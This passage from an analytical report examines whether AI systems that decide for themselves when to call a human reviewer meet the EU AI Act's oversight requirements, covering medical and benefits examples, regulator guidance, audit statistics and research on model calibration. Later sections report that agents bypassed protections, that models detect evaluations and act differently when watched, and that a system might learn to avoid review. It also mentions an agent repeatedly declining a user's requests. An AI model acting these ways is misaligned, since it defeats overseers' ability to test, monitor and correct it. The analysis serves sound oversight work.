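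The agreement makes Doctronic fully responsible for monitoring and operating the system, and patients who suffer harm keep their legal remedies. The licensing division also promises not to discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the AI handled. This gives the clinician some protection for decisions they did not make, as a user-in-charge has in the UK, but the agreement doesn't protect them from a patient's lawsuit.

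### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

In 2022, the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained a CE mark, which allows a product to be sold in the EU, for ChestLink, a system that reports on chest X-rays using a very cautious confidence threshold. ChestLink writes the final report if it is highly confident that the image shows nothing abnormal, and leaves every other image to a radiologist. It never reports a disease by itself, much as some authorities automate approvals but leave refusals to officials.

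*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner et al., 2023) tested the system on past X-rays of 1,529 patients from Danish hospitals. Specialists classed 1,100 of the images as abnormal and 429 as normal. The system would have cleared 130 images without a radiologist, 120 of them normal and 10 abnormal. One of those 10 showed a critical abnormality.

The system referred 99.1% of the abnormal X-rays, but nearly 8% of the images it cleared were abnormal. The trigger in the benefits example refers only 70% of errors, yet just 1% of the unreferred applications contain errors. The X-ray system's rate is higher because most of the X-rays were abnormal to begin with, while few of the benefit decisions were wrong. A hospital that sees only the 99.1% figure could badly misjudge how many of its unread images are abnormal. It would need to know both figures for the X-ray system and measure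 them on its own patients.

Radiologists also miss abnormalities. The hospitals' original reports had identified only about 72% of the abnormal images, so having a person read all 130 would not have guaranteed a better result. The system would have removed only about one image in twelve from radiologists' workload. If no radiologist is free to read a referred image, it waits in the queue, as it would have without the system. This can delay a diagnosis, but the image is not cleared by default.

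### What a benefits authority could copy

The car rules show most fully what an approval of self-triggered review should cover. The medical examples share much of the approach, though Utah's agreement is vague about its threshold and about unanswered referrals. A benefits authority could adapt these conditions to its own system:

- It could let the system decide only listed kinds of application, such as a rent change of less than €100 a month, rather than any file that the system considers simple.
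- It could have an outside body test the trigger before use, instead of relying on the provider's own tests.
- If no official answers a referral in time, the household could keep its existing payment until one does.
- The records could include corrections and successful appeals in unreferred cases, as well as the reason for each referral.
- The authority could accept responsibility for unreferred cases, and hold an official responsible for a referred one only after they have had time to read it.

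Continuing the existing payment is a good default for a family that already receives benefits, but a new applicant has no payment to continue. The authority would need another safe default for that person, perhaps a provisional award, and would have to decide in advance how much money it was willing to lose on awards it later reversed.

### Where the comparison with cars breaks down

A driver in an automated car is not an overseer under Article 14. UN Regulation No. 157 allows drivers to watch a film until the car signals them to take over, whereas Article 14 requires that people be able to monitor a high-risk system and detect when it goes wrong. The AI Act also does not apply Article 14 directly to motor vehicles. An AI provider therefore cannot cite the approval of self-triggered review in cars as proof that it satisfies Article 14. Regulators approve it in cars because the car must be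 safe even when the driver isn't watching, and few providers of AI agents could demonstrate similar safety.

Motorway driving also suits this kind of rule unusually well. A manufacturer can list most of the conditions that should end automated driving, and a tester can recreate many of them on a track. When the car cannot handle a situation, it can usually slow down and stop. There is no such list for an agent that manages someone's correspondence. In the earlier example, the agent kept declining a student's requests, and no sudden event like roadworks signalled that it should call a person.

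Stopping is also harder for an agent. Article 14(4)(e) requires that a high-risk system can halt in a safe state, but an agent that moves a family from one benefit to another might stop after cancelling the old payment and before arranging the new one. Someone would have to design a safe stopping point for each stage of the task. That is possible for a known procedure, but much harder if the agent invents its own steps.

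A provider can bring an agent closer to the car model by giving it less to do. Doctronic did this by limiting a general health chatbot, in this programme, to renewing listed drugs for fixed periods. The chatbot still has to judge what counts as clinically complex, and no track test covers everything that a patient might say. The 2026 rules for driverless cars may be a better model for broader agents, because they require the manufacturer to argue and keep demonstrating that the whole system is safe. But a car manufacturer can count collisions, whereas the provider of an open-ended agent would first have to define what counts as a failure and then find the failures that nobody reported.

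## What regulators and standards bodies say about systems that call for help

Unlike a car manufacturer, the provider of a benefits system can sell it without an authority first approving the trigger that calls for human help, so the provider depends heavily on published guidance. Regulators in the EU, Spain, the United Kingdom and Singapore have issued non-binding guidance. They generally want people to be able to intervene, and some also want the system itself to alert them. None has ruled on whether self-triggered review satisfies Article 14 of the AI Act.

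### Why the EDPS distrusts handovers but recommends them

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, has addressed the subject most directly. Its TechDispatch paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (September 2025) examines assumptions about human oversight that often turn out to be wrong, including the assumption that automated systems will transfer control to people in atypical situations. In the same passage, however, the EDPS recommends building systems that do this. For example, software that checks documents for welfare claims should alert an operator if a case is complex or unclear and, when necessary, hand over control.

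The two positions are consistent. One is that developers should build systems that call for help, and the other is that organisations should not assume these systems will do so every time help is needed.

The EDPS gives two reasons why a handover may not happen. Systems are often bad at assessing the limits of their own abilities, especially in situations that nobody foresaw in training or testing. And a system that does detect uncertainty may carry on because nobody gave it a way to refer the case. Developers can fix the second problem. If the benefits system has a cut-off of 0.90 and a queue for officials, every file with a lower score will reach the queue. The first is much harder to fix, because a misread payslip with a score of 0.97 will not reach the queue.

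Some of the cases that the EDPS wants such software to refer are also harder to detect than others. A program can find a conflict between income records and declared income by comparing two numbers. Undocumented hardship is harder to find because the file contains no document that shows it. The system might infer hardship from a rent that exceeds the applicant's income, but often the file will contain no such clue. A field in which applicants can ask for an official, like the one on German tax returns, would probably work better.

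The EDPS gives Babylon Health's symptom checker, which patients used alongside a service of the UK's National Health Service, as a warning. It cites a 2018 report in which the healthcare regulator raised concerns that the chatbot had failed to detect serious conditions such as heart attacks. A chatbot that fails to detect a heart attack will not call a doctor about it. The EDPS therefore also wants guardrails that halt or change what a system does in conditions it is ill-equipped to handle. For instance, the benefits system could refuse to process any payslip format it had not been tested on, even when its confidence in the income figure was high.

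The paper also defines oversight as monitoring the system's operation, evaluating its decisions and being able to intervene, which is more than answering alerts. Drawing on research by Sterz and colleagues, the EDPS lists four conditions for effective oversight: a means of overriding the system, access to the relevant information, the freedom to use both, and intentions that suit the role. Officials who see only referred files lack information about the other 9,000, so they are not overseeing the system in the EDPS's sense either.

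Even when a system does hand a case to a person, that person may be unprepared for it. The EDPS cites Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, which points out that automation leaves people with the tasks that designers could not automate. In the benefits office, officials would receive the hardest files and lose practice on the easy ones. Social media companies already work this way on a large scale. Their software flags posts that may be harmful, and moderators, often employed by subcontractors in poor conditions, have seconds to judge each one.

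The paper has little legal weight. The EDPS states that the paper offers no legal interpretation, and a national benefits authority would answer to its own country's regulators in any case. But the paper's explanation of why handovers fail does not depend on any particular law.

### The EDPS checklist

The paper led to the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in May 2026. It is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, and the EDPS says it is not a formal test of compliance and does not determine where the law requires oversight. Several of its controls would still help a benefits authority find missed cases.

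The first is sampling. The EDPS suggests checking a fixed share of decision logs, such as 10%, including both positive and negative outcomes. The benefits authority would then read about 1,000 files. If it drew them at random, about 900 would be unreferred, and careful reviewers would find about 9 of the 90 missed errors among them. Reviewing those 900 files at ten minutes each would take 150 hours. But the checklist does not specify a mix of referred and unreferred cases. An authority could take its whole sample from the referred files, include plenty of approvals and refusals, and learn nothing about the errors its trigger misses.

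The EDPS also recommends regularly injecting anomalies to keep operators alert, and recording how accurately and quickly they respond. It adds that this must not harm anyone or make operators perform worse. In self-triggered review, a faulty file placed directly in an official's queue tests only the official. If the authority submits 50 invented applications with faulty payslips, it tests the trigger as well. If the system refers 35 of them and officials catch 30 of those, the trigger has missed 15 and the officials 5, so the authority knows to work on the trigger first.

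Another control is "stop-the-line" authority, a term from manufacturing. Operators who suspect a systemic problem should be able to pause the entire system without fear of reprisal. This would let officials who handle referrals protect applicants whose files they never see. For example, an official who noticed the same misread figure in three referred files from one employer could stop the system before it decided the claims of that employer's other workers. This authority would not have helped with the new payslip format, because the system referred none of the affected files.

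The checklist contains one control that self-triggered review could hardly meet. The EDPS recommends that more than one person independently check decisions with legal effects or a high impact on people's rights. A decision on a benefit has legal effects, so the recommendation, read literally, would require at least two officials to check each of the 10,000 applications. Self-triggered review provides one official for the referred files and none for the rest. An institution that leaves the box unticked has not broken the law, but it should be able to justify the gap.

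The checklist has no item on whether the system can call for help, although the EDPS had recommended automatic alerts eight months earlier. The EDPS does include an escalation procedure, but people rather than the system start it, when they disagree with each other or with a highly confident system. This usefully complements a confidence threshold, which never refers a file because the system's confidence is high.

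#### When frequent intervention is a bad sign

The EDPS warns that if a system needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm, its design is deficient, and it should not go into production until the risks have been dealt with. This could count against self-triggered review, in which people intervene all the time by design. The EDPS gives no figure for "frequent", and the rate of intervention depends on whether one counts referrals or changed decisions. The benefits system refers 10% of applications, but officials who corrected every error in those files would change only 210 decisions, or 2.1% of the total.

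Counting referrals would be a mistake, because it would reward a system for referring fewer files. By this measure, the benefits system would have become fitter for deployment when it stopped referring files from self-employed applicants, although it then missed more errors. Counting corrections has the same flaw, since officials can't correct errors in files they never see. A better measure is how often the system's proposals are wrong across all applications, which is 3% in the example. The authority can estimate this only by sampling both the files the system referred and those it didn't.

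On this reading, the warning is sensible. It is aimed at organisations that deploy a poor system and expect staff to make up for its failings, and it doesn't rule out a good system that leaves some cases to people.

### Spain's recommendation that a person validate each action

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, is stricter. Its legally non-binding guide to Article 14, *Companies developing compliance with requirements* (2025), came out of the country's regulatory sandbox, where companies and authorities work out together how to apply the Act. AESIA last revised the guide on 10 December 2025 and planned to update it once the EU had approved the Digital Omnibus. The EU gave that approval in July 2026.

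AESIA uses "in the loop" for human intervention in every action and "on the loop" for review after the system has acted, with the possibility of reversing the result. Baum and Laux define "on the loop" more broadly, to include someone who can veto a decision before it takes effect. For high-risk uses, AESIA usually recommends that a person validate each action, even if there are a great many. It describes review after the fact as "not particularly recommended" because damage to fundamental rights may be hard to reverse.

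One of AESIA's invented examples closely resembles the benefits system. In the example, software analyses families' requests for aid and proposes an amount for each, and a public official examines every request and validates the amount. AESIA's reasons for this individual review are that the decision has a large impact on the family and does not have to be immediate. On this advice, officials would have to validate all 10,000 applications and could not audit a random sample of the unreferred applications instead.

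The guide's other example is a smart insulin pump. The system proposes each dose, and a doctor validates or adjusts it before the patient receives it. Staff also handle alerts that the system or the patient triggers. AESIA therefore expects the system to call for help, but it also expects the doctor to check every dose, whether or not there is an alert.

This advice is hard to apply to real devices, and AESIA says that its examples do not come from real experience. Some insulin pumps already on the market adjust the dose every few minutes, too often for a doctor to approve each change. For these pumps, well-tested alerts and firm limits on the dose are more realistic safeguards. The advice makes much more sense for family aid, where a wait of a day or two is usually tolerable.

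#### How this fits with Article 14

AESIA usually recommends that a person validate each action. This goes beyond what Article 14 requires as read by Baum and Laux and by Bauer, who accept supervision without approval of each decision. AESIA does not claim that the article requires such validation, and elsewhere in the guide it accepts that human involvement in every decision is often neither possible nor desirable. It adds that the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more demanding its verification and governance should be.

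A provider could use that last principle to argue for self-triggered review, offering stronger testing and larger audits in place of approval of each case. The argument would be easier to make for small changes in payment than for refusals. A Spanish provider should include it in its risk assessment, because the agency that wrote the recommendation may later inspect the system.

AESIA leaves the level of autonomy to the deployer, while the provider builds the mechanisms that each level needs. This can be reconciled with Article 14(3) if the provider identifies the available levels before sale. The company that sells the benefits system could offer one mode in which officials approve everything and another in which the system refers only doubtful files, and the authority would choose between them. AESIA's division of work gives the system no part in that choice. If the system switched itself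 from the first mode to the second after a few months of good results, it would be making a decision that belongs to the authority.

The guide also recommends a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces wrong outputs to test whether staff notice. For example, it might propose an amount of aid that does not match a family's income. AESIA would allow this only in test environments, because in live use it could cause a real error. The EDPS is more permissive and accepts regular injections of anomalies as long as they do no harm. AESIA's version is safer but less informative, because officials who know they are in a test are likely to pay more attention than usual.

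### The ICO's work on agents

The UK's ICO has published a good deal about AI agents in 2026 but has not decided what it expects of an agent that chooses when to call a person. It began in January with a report on agentic AI. The report's closing chapter, *Next steps*, describes it as early-stage thinking that should not be treated as guidance.

In its chapter *Data protection and privacy risks*, the ICO says that organisations using agents to make decisions about people would need to consider how people can contest those decisions and how humans can intervene in them effectively and meaningfully. This makes the organisation responsible for arranging intervention, but leaves open whether the agent may start it.

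Another ICO chapter, *Innovation opportunities*, lists tools the regulator would like developers to work on for controlling agents, including monitoring, auditing, explainability and permission structures. The list does not include agents that call for help, but permissions could produce a similar result, since an agent without permission to issue refusals has to pass them to an official. The ICO also asks for research on which tasks agents can and cannot perform well, which an authority would need to decide where to withhold permission.

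In May, the ICO (2026) told the government that its work for 2026/27 would include a code of practice on AI and dedicated guidance on agents. It opened a call for evidence on 8 October. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, describes a 37-page document in which the regulator explains how it currently interprets data protection law for agents under six themes, including automated decision-making. The document is not binding, but the responses, which were due by 20 November, will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, and the ICO takes statutory codes into account when it enforces the law.

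*UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (Rijo, 2026) counts 30 requests for evidence in the ICO's call. Five concern automated decisions, and the most specific is about how logging can support compliance when a decision has several stages. This matters for self-triggered review because the choice not to call anyone is itself a stage. A benefits agent might read the payslip, check the employer, work out the income, decide whether to ask an official and then pay. If the log records only the times it asked, that stage is missing for every case it didn't refer, and nobody can later compare those cases with similar ones it did.

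Under other themes, the ICO wants to hear about tamper-evident logs of which agent took each action, and about summaries of what an agent did and with whose data. An authority could use such records to draw its audit sample without relying on the agent's own account. According to Rijo, the ICO also concedes that many of the problems with agents need technical and organisational solutions as well as policy.

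The ICO has been firmer about responsibility. When it opened the call, its director of technology regulation, Richard Nevinson, said that agents' autonomy is "not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). The regulator had contacted OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent tests and deployments. In some reported cases, agents had bypassed protections and used unauthorised channels. Such an agent might also get around a rule requiring it to stop and ask.

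The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (13 November 2026), a report on online advertising, applies the same principle. An organisation remains responsible for campaigns that an agent runs for it, and as automation increases, it has to show that it understands and oversees the systems it builds, buys or uses. The ICO also wants organisations to obtain evidence about controls from their suppliers rather than rely on labels or contractual assurances. By the same reasoning, a benefits authority should not accept a vendor's description of its product as "human-in-the-loop" without seeing how many errors the trigger fails to flag.

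The ICO's draft guidance of March 2026 still treats cases the agent does not refer to a person as solely automated decisions. The ICO has not yet settled how reliably the agent must judge when to call for help, or what evidence an organisation needs to show that reliability. The code of practice would be the natural place to settle both.

### Singapore's approval checkpoints

Singapore took a more practical approach to agents in January 2026, when its Infocomm Media Development Authority published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. The framework is voluntary, although organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. It recommends that they define significant checkpoints at which a person must approve the agent's next step, for example before a high-stakes or irreversible action.

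People set these checkpoints in advance, based on what the agent is about to do rather than how confident it is. The checkpoints therefore work like the fixed rule that sends every proposed refusal to an official. They stop an agent that is confidently wrong, but they don't catch a mistake in an action that looks routine, such as an award that is too low.

Vaguely worded checkpoints can also bring back self-triggered review. If one covers "any high-stakes payment", the agent has to judge which payments are high-stakes. The framework does not interpret European law, so a provider cannot claim to meet Article 14 just by following it. The provider could still use the checkpoints as one of the oversight measures it identifies before sale.

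### Technical standards

A harmonised European standard would carry more weight than any of this guidance, but the relevant draft, prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight, was still unpublished in October 2026. No provider can rely on it to show that a system may start its own handovers until the standards bodies publish it and the EU cites it as a harmonised standard.

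The Commission's draft guidelines and its preliminary thinking on agents do not fill the gap either. A provider of self-triggered review would most need the standard or the Commission to specify how to test a trigger, how many of the cases the system did not refer to sample, and what to log when the system does not call for help. If the standard required only that a system be able to alert an overseer, the hardest part of the question would remain unresolved.

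ISO/IEC TS 8200, a 2024 technical specification on the controllability of automated AI systems, comes closer to the subject. It covers how people can observe a system's state, the process and cost of transferring control, and how to deal with uncertainty during a transfer. AESIA's guide lists it as a reference, under its early work-item label, but makes no specific recommendation based on it. Because it is not a harmonised European standard, following it creates no presumption that a system complies with the AI Act.

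The idea that a handover creates extra work is still useful. When the benefits system refers a file at the start, an official needs perhaps half an hour to decide it. If an agent has already written to the employer, cancelled one payment and started another before it asks for help, the official first has to find out what it did and which steps can still be undone. A provider could reduce this extra work by making the agent ask before any step that is hard to reverse, and by testing how long officials need to take over at each stage. These measures improve the handovers that take place, but they don't help when the agent does not identify a reason to hand over a file.

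## Whether self-triggered review catches the cases that matter

Article 14 requires effective oversight. The benefits system's trigger looks fairly good, but only because the example gives the correct answer for every case. A real authority would not know that its system had missed 90 errors and would have to estimate the number by auditing files the system did not refer. Studies of language models and agents show that many ask for help at the wrong times, though newer models do better. Tests before release also may not predict how a system behaves in use. Even so, selective referral can produce better decisions than having officials approve everything, provided the authority measures what the trigger misses.

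### Two measures of a trigger

An authority needs to know both the share of errors its system refers (210 of 300 in the benefits example, or 70%) and the error rate among the cases it does not refer (90 of 9,000, or 1%). The first figure can look excellent even when the second does not, as with the X-ray system tested in Denmark.

Officials cannot work out from the referred files what share of its errors the system refers. The share is *R*/(*R* + *M*), where *R* is the number of errors in the referred files and *M* is the number of errors the system did not refer. Careful officials can find *R*, which is 210, but not *M*, because they would receive the same files whatever its value. The system refers 95% of its errors if *M* is 10, 70% if *M* is 90, and 34% if *M* is 400.

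### What a random audit can establish

A random audit of 900 unreferred files should find about 9 of the 90 missed cases, though the number will vary by chance. An authority that finds exactly 9 can be 95% confident that the system missed between about 40 and 170 cases in total, which means it could have referred from 55% to 84% of its errors. That range is wide, but it would rule out a claim that the system refers 95% of its errors.

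An audit that finds no errors doesn't prove that there are none. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that *n* randomly drawn files are all correct is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. It falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so statisticians use 3/*n* as the 95% upper bound on the error rate after a clean sample. The authority therefore needs 600 clean files to support a claim that fewer than 0.5% of unreferred decisions are wrong, and 3,000 to support a claim of under 0.1%. Even with 600 clean files, up to 45 of the 9,000 decisions could be wrong.

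A good trigger can easily fail this test. If the true error rate were 0.25%, half the claimed maximum, a sample of 600 files would contain no errors only about 22% of the time. With one error in the sample, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the authority would need roughly 950 files to support the same claim. The authority should therefore choose a sample large enough to tolerate a few errors, and fix the size beforehand so that it can't keep drawing files until it happens to get a sample with no errors.

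These calculations assume that auditors recognise every error. If they catch only 80% of the errors that the authority plants to test them, the authority needs 750 apparently clean files instead of 600. Auditors can also find errors that aren't there. Competent officials sometimes disagree about a file, and if they disagreed in 2% of cases, the disagreements would outnumber the real errors in this example. A second official should confirm each error before the authority counts it.

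Random selection also has to continue for as long as the system runs, as German tax law requires for its risk filter, because the inputs can change. Even if reviewers find no errors in a March sample, the system could still misread a payslip format that first appears in April.

### Low averages and small groups

An overall error rate of 1% can include a much higher rate for one group. In the earlier examples, 500 applicants had foreign payslips and the system referred 300 of them, leaving 200 unreferred. If 40 of the 90 missed cases are among those 200, their error rate is 20%, compared with about 0.6% for the other 8,800 unreferred applicants. Applicants with foreign payslips might even look well protected, because the system sends 60% of the group's files to officials.

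The audit of 900 files would include about 20 from this group, with about 4 errors. That is nearly half of all the errors in the audit, from about 2% of the files, but auditors would see the pattern only if someone broke down the results by type of payslip. Once the authority suspects a problem, it can check all 200 files in about 33 hours, at ten minutes each. A group that nobody thought to look for is harder to find. Auditors can help by recording what the files with errors have in common, even if the feature seems irrelevant to the claim.

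The overall referral rate can also be high when the system misses many of the most serious errors. Suppose wrongful refusals, which may leave families without any income, make up 30 of the 90 missed errors and 20 of the 210 referred ones. The system then refers 70% of all errors but only 40% of the wrongful refusals. An authority that reports only the 70% would overstate how well the trigger protects people. It should measure the share separately for each serious kind of error, or avoid the problem by sending every proposed refusal to an official.

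### Whether language models know when to refer a case

A language model that decides whether to refer a case has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right and then decide whether that is good enough. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, treat these as separate abilities. If reviewing a case costs *c*<sub>review</sub> and a wrong decision costs *c*<sub>error</sub>, the cheapest policy is to refer the case whenever the probability of being right is below

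1 − *c*<sub>review</sub>/*c*<sub>error</sub>.

If an official's review costs €25 and a wrong decision does €250 of harm, the cut-off should be 0.90. For a wrongful refusal that does €2,500 of harm, it should be 0.99. This is a good reason to use different cut-offs for different kinds of decision. The formula assumes that the model's estimates are accurate. If a model overestimates its chances of being right by five percentage points, a cut-off of 0.90 works like a cut-off of 0.85.

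DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on records of human decisions, including loan approvals and the moderation of Wikipedia comments. Each model made a prediction and then chose whether to act on it or refer the case to a person. The researchers usually gave the model a hint with a stated accuracy. For example, they told it that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. They could then work out the accuracy at which each model referred half its cases.

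The stated accuracy at which a model referred half its cases varied widely. It was about 53% for GPT-5-mini, which therefore acted on predictions little better than a coin toss, and 91% for GPT-5-nano. Neither a model's size nor its design predicted this level. If a provider replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini and left the instructions unchanged, referrals could fall sharply.

The models also judged their own accuracy poorly. They were overconfident in 201 of the 304 combinations of model and condition examined (66%). GPT-5-mini seemed well calibrated on average, estimating its accuracy at 80% when it was 78%. A provider that checked only that average would have missed that the model underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 points on some loan applications and overestimated it by as much as 27 on some Wikipedia comments.

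Better instructions helped some models. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a wrong answer carried four times the penalty of a referral, and gave it more room to reason, it chose correctly between acting and referring 87.1% of the time, up from 64.7%. Training worked better. A small model that learned to calculate the expected penalties made the right choice in every case but one, including on a kind of task it had not seen in training. However, it took its accuracy figures from the hint. Without the hint, it made them up, and its score fell to about 84%. Benefit applications don't come with a reliable estimate of how likely the system is to get them right, so the lower figure is more relevant to the authority.

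All eight models are old, and current ones may well have different thresholds. The advice to measure a model's referral behaviour before using it still holds, because nobody could have deduced these thresholds from the models' other properties. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically, for a weaker model that passes hard tasks to a stronger one. It proves that the losses from badly timed handovers have a limit, which depends on how well calibrated the weaker model's confidence is.

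### Whether agents notice what they don't know

Agents have a harder job, because the reason to ask may appear only halfway through the work. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested this at Scale AI in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, using 300 programming and database tasks. They removed or obscured three to five essential pieces of information in each task, 1,131 in total. In one database task, the agent had to count "quick pit stops" without a definition of quick. The agents could ask a simulated colleague, which supplied the missing information if the question was specific enough.

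The four models tested solved 75–89% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts when they were given all the information. When they had to decide for themselves what to ask, they solved 4–24%. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model on the database tasks, asked questions about 61% of the information gaps in those tasks but only 35% of those in the programming tasks. For GPT-5.3-Codex, the figures were 14% and 24%, respectively. Often the agents made a plausible assumption and continued. In other cases they detected that something was uncertain but still got it wrong, or asked questions too broad to be useful.

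The share of gaps that an agent asks about is the closest counterpart to the share of errors referred. But the benchmark doesn't measure how often agents fail in ordinary work, because it includes only tasks that models could almost never solve without asking. A benefits office would also have thousands of complete files in which the agent has no reason to ask anyone.

In one of the additional tests, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. A benefits agent that decides at the outset whether to call an official would therefore probably miss many problems it could notice later, so it should reconsider before each important step.

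Newer models are better at asking. Scale Labs, the company's research arm, lists later scores of 79.7 for Muse Wonder 1.0, 66.9 for MuseSpark 1.3 and 65.3 for GPT-6 Astra. All three are higher than any score the four earlier models achieved on either type of task, whether for asking or for solving tasks with the help of questions. Training can also improve the skill. When Trinh and colleagues rewarded a fairly small model for asking relevant questions, it asked better ones and solved more tasks, and the improvement carried over between programming and databases. So agents' poor judgement about when to ask may be temporary. A provider would still need to test its own agent on its own kind of file, since Claude Opus 4.6 did much worse at programming than with databases.

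### How often agents ask in everyday use

For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the AI developer Anthropic analysed half a million sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent. The agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and the difference grew as tasks became more complex. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted in 7.1%, according to the study's figures as reproduced by the software company Cosmic. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks something or is interrupted.

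These figures show that an agent can start a large share of its contact with its user. Anthropic acknowledges that they don't show that it asks at the right moments. Many of the questions had little to do with oversight. In a sample of the agent's stops, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches and 12% were to request missing passwords or access. Only 11% were to get approval or confirmation before acting, the closest equivalent to a benefits agent asking an official before it refuses a claim.

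Users' interruptions are some evidence of the cases the agent missed. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and in some of those cases the agent should presumably have asked. But users can interrupt only when they notice a problem, so interruptions don't capture every missed case. The percentages are approximate because Anthropic used Claude to classify the reasons.

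Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, doubt that users are in a good position to notice an agent's mistakes. A person who uses an agent has to pursue their own goal while approving its actions, checking its results and anticipating what might go wrong. The agent produces plans, reasoning and tool calls faster than anyone can read them. Experienced programmers therefore take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes, or that code is correct because it passes the tests. Mitchell and colleagues argue that prolonged use of automation also weakens the skills people need to catch mistakes. Their position paper draws on other people's research, some of it preliminary, but it identifies a real weakness in counting interruptions as evidence of oversight, because a user who never interrupts may be satisfied or may have stopped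 following what the agent does.

### Why tests before release may not predict behaviour in use

A provider has to test the trigger before sale, but the results may not hold once an authority starts using it. For example, applicants submit documents the testers didn't think of, officials change settings, and people gradually adjust how they work with the system. Anthropic concludes that the autonomy an agent exercises depends on the model, the user and the product together, so tests before release cannot fully establish it.

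A newer problem is that models increasingly recognise tests. Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, uses "evaluation awareness" to mean the ability to tell a test from real use and to behave differently as a result. Gonzales (2026) reports in *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* that OpenAI has acknowledged that its models get better at detecting tests with each generation, and that this makes it harder to measure how often they break rules outside the laboratory.

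A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave exactly as it would in real use. Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 found signs in 43% of transcripts that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company does not report how awareness changed those choices, so readers can't tell whether the model looked safer than it is.

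In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. With the same line, the previous version's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment with one artificial task, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

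*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in comparable real situations. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but describing the test's purpose moved the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was correct. Tests can therefore make a system look either more or less dangerous than it is, and a provider cannot correct its test score by subtracting a fixed amount.

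These experiments show why a regulator should not treat a provider's figure of 70% as settled, though none of them measured whether a system refers benefit applications to officials. A system may also have learned to avoid review.

An audit of real decisions is less vulnerable to this problem. If the authority draws the sample after the system has finished the files, the system cannot single out the ones officials will check, so the audit measures how the trigger works in ordinary use. Tests before release are still necessary, because without them the system would first be tested on real applicants, but they can't replace these audits. A second AI system that monitors the first might not be an adequate replacement either. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, based on the institute's tests of models before release, that several of the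 properties that allow monitors to catch a misbehaving agent are weakening.

### Whether reviewing everything would be better

Supporters of self-triggered review can fairly reply that people also miss errors when they have to approve everything. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users who face one request after another stop paying close attention to what they approve. In the benefits office, only 3% of all files contain an error, compared with 21% of the referred ones. An official who reads every file would find nothing wrong in 32 of every 33, which would add to automation bias in tempting them to trust the next proposal.

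The comparison depends mainly on how much time officials have. Suppose, to use invented figures, that they catch 90% of errors when they spend half an hour on a file but only 40% when they spend three minutes.

| Arrangement | Officials' time | Errors corrected | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the 1,000 referred files for half an hour each | 500 hours | 189 | 111 |
| Review all 10,000 files for three minutes each | 500 hours | 120 | 180 |
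| Review all 10,000 files for half an hour each | 5,000 hours | 270 | 30 |

With 500 hours available, selective referral leaves fewer errors unless three-minute reviews of every file catch more than 63% of them. With 5,000 hours, universal review is far better. The case for selective referral therefore depends on staff being scarce, and an authority that could afford more officials should not use it to justify less review. It also depends on the system referring enough of its errors. If the system referred only 34% of them and missed 400, officials would catch more by reading every file quickly.

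Universal review can catch errors that the system makes with high confidence, an advantage the table leaves out. If the system confidently misreads an applicant's payslip, the trigger won't send the file to an official. Under universal review, even a hurried official might notice that the income looks wrong, and officials may also spot a new payslip format within days. A random audit recovers some of this benefit. Auditing 900 files at ten minutes each would add 150 hours to the 500, but it would find only about a tenth of the missed cases, and the other applicants would still depend on the trigger.

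Evidence on which approach works better in practice is thin. Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. The company infers that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. It advises policymakers against requiring approval of every action, which it believes would cause friction without necessarily improving safety. Anthropic sells the product, so it has an interest in that advice. It also admits that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Moreover, programmers can run code to see whether it works, but an official can't test a benefit decision that way.

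The case for universal approval also has gaps. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of research on agents, finds that tests of one system that relies heavily on approvals were informative but did not show that such supervision stays effective over long periods or with many tasks. Mitchell and colleagues' criticism applies to both approaches, because people who rarely need to intervene also lose the ability to do so well. Mitchell and colleagues recommend training staff to recognise fatigue, rotating them, and building pauses into the work. The benefits authority could rotate officials between referred files, random audits and some applications that they decide from scratch, so that they keep practising on ordinary cases.

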